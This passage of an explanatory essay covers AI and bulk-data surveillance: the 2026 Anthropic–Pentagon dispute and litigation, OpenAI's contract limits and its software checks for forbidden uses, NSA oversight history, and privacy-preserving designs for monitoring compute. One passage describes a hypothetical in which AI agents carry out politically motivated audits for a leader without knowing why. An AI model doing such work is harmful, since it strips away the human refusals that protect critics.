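The same ability could make a search for machines less intrusive. Software could scan flow records for the pattern of a large cluster and delete everything else before anyone looked at it. The public would have to trust that the agency had set the software to look only for clusters.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 the Pentagon and one of its suppliers, Anthropic, fought publicly over who may use AI to analyze bulk data. The Pentagon had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and in January it asked to use Claude for all lawful purposes. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance within the United States. He supported lawful foreign intelligence work. He objected to domestic mass surveillance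 on the grounds that agencies can legally buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations, and that AI can assemble these records into a picture of anyone's life.

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the Pentagon had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. *Pentagon’s Anthropic Request Is Simple, Common-Sense* (Salcedo, 2026) reported that he also insisted no company would dictate the terms on which the military makes operational decisions.

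If mass surveillance is already illegal, a contract that forbids it should not restrict the Pentagon any further, but press accounts of the talks suggest that Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about what the phrase covers. Bang and Gallagher cite a *New York Times* report that Anthropic was willing to let the NSA use Claude on classified material collected under FISA, but not on unclassified, commercial bulk data about Americans. The Decoder's *Inside the Anthropic-Pentagon breakdown* reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, wanted to process records that included location data and browsing histories. Parnell's statement is consistent with these reports if the Pentagon doesn't count the analysis of lawfully bought data as surveillance.

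On 27 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and the department then cancelled its contracts with the company. Three appeals judges later said in an order that Anthropic's refusal prompted the decision (Reason, *Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation of Claude*, 2026).

Anthropic challenged the Pentagon's supply chain risk label in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. EFF's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) reports that a federal judge in California found the label was unlawful retaliation for the company's speech. In Washington, a federal appeals court upheld the label under the other law, two to one, on 25 September. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority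 saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the restrictions the company builds into Claude would block tasks the contract allowed.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably grant it, because the court has overturned three rulings in the executive's favour since 2018. Neither lawsuit has settled whether the government may use AI to analyse bulk data about Americans.

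### What OpenAI's contract covers

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon on 28 February. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says the company shares both of Anthropic's limits and adds a third on high-stakes automated decisions, such as "social credit" scores. The original contract allowed all lawful purposes but ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' "private information". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) pointed out that the contract did not mention data the government buys.

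An amendment on 2 March closed part of that gap. It prohibits deliberate tracking or monitoring of Americans, including with commercially acquired personal information. The Pentagon also confirmed that the NSA and its other intelligence agencies would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

Laperruque (2026), in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense*, doubts that the new wording is enough. Agencies usually describe Americans' records in a bought dataset as incidental, so the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" may not protect those records. His example is location data that US Special Operations Command bought from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If only 1% of the users were Americans, the military would have obtained the movements of nearly a million Americans without deliberately tracking anyone. The government has also long maintained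 that surveillance means collecting data, not searching data it already holds.

Another disagreement is about what happens if the rules change. Fortune's *OpenAI’s Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026) quotes a critic, Jain, who saw nothing in the published terms to stop the Pentagon from rewriting the policies cited in them. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today. The published extract supports this for autonomous weapons, where it cites a dated directive, but it names the surveillance laws without specifying a version.

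OpenAI relies on technical controls as well. It runs the model on its own cloud service, uses software to check for forbidden uses, and has security-cleared staff working alongside the government. *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, a personal post by someone at the company, argues that these checks need not be perfect, because mass surveillance takes so many requests that the software would probably detect some of them. But software that misclassifies one request may misclassify all similar ones, and an alert only helps if someone is willing to act on it. OpenAI could then end the contract, though it does not expect to need to.

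EFF objects to leaving the public's privacy to contracts, because a few officials and executives then decide it in private. AFPI, a policy group that supported the government in court, objects to company limits because it believes decisions about lawful military operations belong to officials who answer to voters, and a supplier should not be able to veto them. Both objections are good reasons for Congress to write the rule itself.

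### How well oversight has worked

Congress and the courts eventually stopped one large programme. For about a decade, the NSA used a law on business records to collect records of most Americans' phone calls in bulk. Edward Snowden revealed the programme in 2013. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the law had never authorised it, and Congress replaced it with a narrower system in which phone companies kept the records and the NSA requested specific ones.

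In 2018 the NSA announced that, even under the narrower system, phone companies had sent it records it had no right to receive. It could not separate these from the rest, so it deleted everything it had collected under the system since 2015. A federal privacy board later reported that the system had cost about $100 million over four years and had twice given the FBI information it did not already have.

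Secrecy often keeps courts from hearing such cases. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 because the plaintiffs could not show that the government had intercepted their messages. An appeals court ended another challenge in 2021 because defending the programme would have required the government to reveal state secrets. Laperruque writes that no independent court has reviewed the government's data purchases, and that the executive has never published its reasons for thinking them constitutional.

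Inspectors can examine secret programmes, but in the United States the president can remove many of these inspectors. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general, the officials who investigate departments from within. He also removed the three Democratic members of the privacy board, leaving it with one member, too few to take formal decisions. Congress let Section 702 lapse in 2026 without settling the dispute over warrants, but collection continued.

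Crypto miners quickly got a judge to halt the EIA's electricity survey. They knew about the survey because the government had sent it to them, and they had lawyers, as well as trade secrets to protect. Oversight is therefore more dependable when an authority openly asks companies about their machines than when an agency searches data about people who never find out.

### The case for monitoring early

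The security argument for monitoring begins with the harm a hidden cluster might do. Its owner might train a model that could help someone make a pathogen or shut down a power grid, endangering people who had no say in the risk. The owner could skip every safety test, and other countries would have no warning. States are also unlikely to limit their own AI work if they cannot check whether rivals are doing the same.

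Supporters can add that early monitoring protects privacy. Congress passed the Patriot Act, which widened government surveillance, within seven weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001, and only one senator voted against it. A disaster involving AI could lead to a similarly hasty law. If governments began registering chips at the factory now, they would already know where most of them were. Otherwise, officials would have to search buildings, bank accounts and messages to find millions more chips in unknown hands.

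This reasoning is convincing for chips, because a missed sale is hard to reconstruct later, but less convincing as a prediction about lawmakers. The United States already had a surveillance law with its own court in 2001, and Congress still added broader powers. Early monitoring reduces the risk of harsh measures mainly if it prevents the disaster.

The argument also has no obvious stopping point. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that if a technology ever let individuals cause mass destruction cheaply, preventing it might require close surveillance of nearly everyone. If dangerous models ever needed only a few chips, both the case for monitoring homes and the harm to privacy would grow.

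### The case against trusting the monitor

Civil-liberties advocates point out that governments seldom give up emergency powers on time. The national emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force in 2025. The part of the Patriot Act that the NSA used for phone records was due to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress kept renewing it until 2020. The expiry dates had some value because they forced repeated debates and the power did finally lapse, though more than 14 years late.

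A deeper worry is that surveillance could help a government stay in power. *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* points out that authoritarian governments have needed large numbers of obedient people. In East Germany, the secret police had informants amounting to about 1% of the population, in addition to full-time staff. Some of those people could refuse an order, warn a target or leak a document. If AI agents did the work, a leader might need only the few people who control the models. The post describes a hypothetical automated tax agency that audits the leader's political enemies. No single agent in it can tell why it received a particular name.

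Control over compute could add to this power, because a government that decides who may own chips could refuse them to a newspaper, an opposition party or a company that criticises it. The California ruling makes this fear more credible, because the judge found that the Pentagon had used a national-security label to punish a company's speech. But the appeals court upheld a similar label, so American judges disagree on how easily officials may exclude a company they distrust.

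The risk also depends on who holds the information. A database of phone locations gives a government much more to use against an ordinary critic than a register of large data centres does, even if an agency bought the database to look for builders.

### Designs that narrow the conflict

Engineers and lawyers have proposed ways to check machines while learning as little as possible about people. Some of these methods are in use, mostly outside AI.

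| Design | What exists | What is still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| High thresholds | European and Californian rules for developers whose models use more than 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations | An international limit with checks on chips |
| Reports that reveal only totals | Secure aggregation, which Google uses to learn from phone keyboards | Tamper-resistant compute reports from AI chips |
| Inspections that protect secrets | Rules for chemical-weapons inspectors; prototype devices for nuclear warheads | Equivalent checks of AI training |
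| Independent audit | Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner | An auditor for searches of compute data |
| Deletion rules | Time limits in American and British surveillance law | Automatic deletion of everything unrelated to computing sites |

High thresholds are the simplest of these protections because they exempt small businesses and homes. But they protect people only while dangerous models need a lot of compute.

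Secure aggregation lets an authority learn a total without learning any of the numbers added to get it. Suppose three companies have 400, 700 and 900 chips. Each pair of companies agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its count and the other subtracts from its own.

| Company | Calculation | Number it reports |
|---|---|---|
| A | 400 + 5,312 + 1,870 | 7,582 |
| B | 700 − 5,312 + 2,604 | −2,008 |
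| C | 900 − 1,870 − 2,604 | −3,574 |
| Total | The random numbers cancel | 2,000 |

The authority learns that the companies have 2,000 chips between them, which it could compare with factory records, but not whether any one company has exceeded a limit. To show that it has not, a company would have to give the authority a cryptographic proof that its own number is below the limit. Neither method can detect a false count, so the chips themselves would have to produce the numbers in a way their owner could not alter. Nvidia's H100 can already sign a report on some of the software it is running, but no government receives compute totals from such chips.

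Arms inspectors have more experience of protecting secrets. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, a factory may cover sensitive equipment and limit what inspectors see, as long as it answers their concerns in some other way. Between 1996 and 2002 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on a device that would measure the plutonium in a sealed container and show only a red or green light. They built prototypes but never used one in a real inspection. Oxford researchers propose a separate, trusted data centre that would do a similar job for AI, but nobody has built it.

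Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge whose staff inspect the intelligence agencies, is the closest existing model for an independent auditor. The office can look at secret records and publishes a yearly report. MI5 still kept data unlawfully for years before the office learned of it, so the right to inspect does not guarantee that inspectors will find violations. Human auditors can check only a sample of an agency's searches, but an AI model could read the recorded reason for every search and pass the doubtful ones to a person.

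Deletion rules are hard to verify because an agency can copy data before deleting the original. It is safest if the company that holds the records filters them before handing them over, so that the agency has nothing to delete, but an agency can seldom arrange this when it is looking for a hidden site in a rival state.
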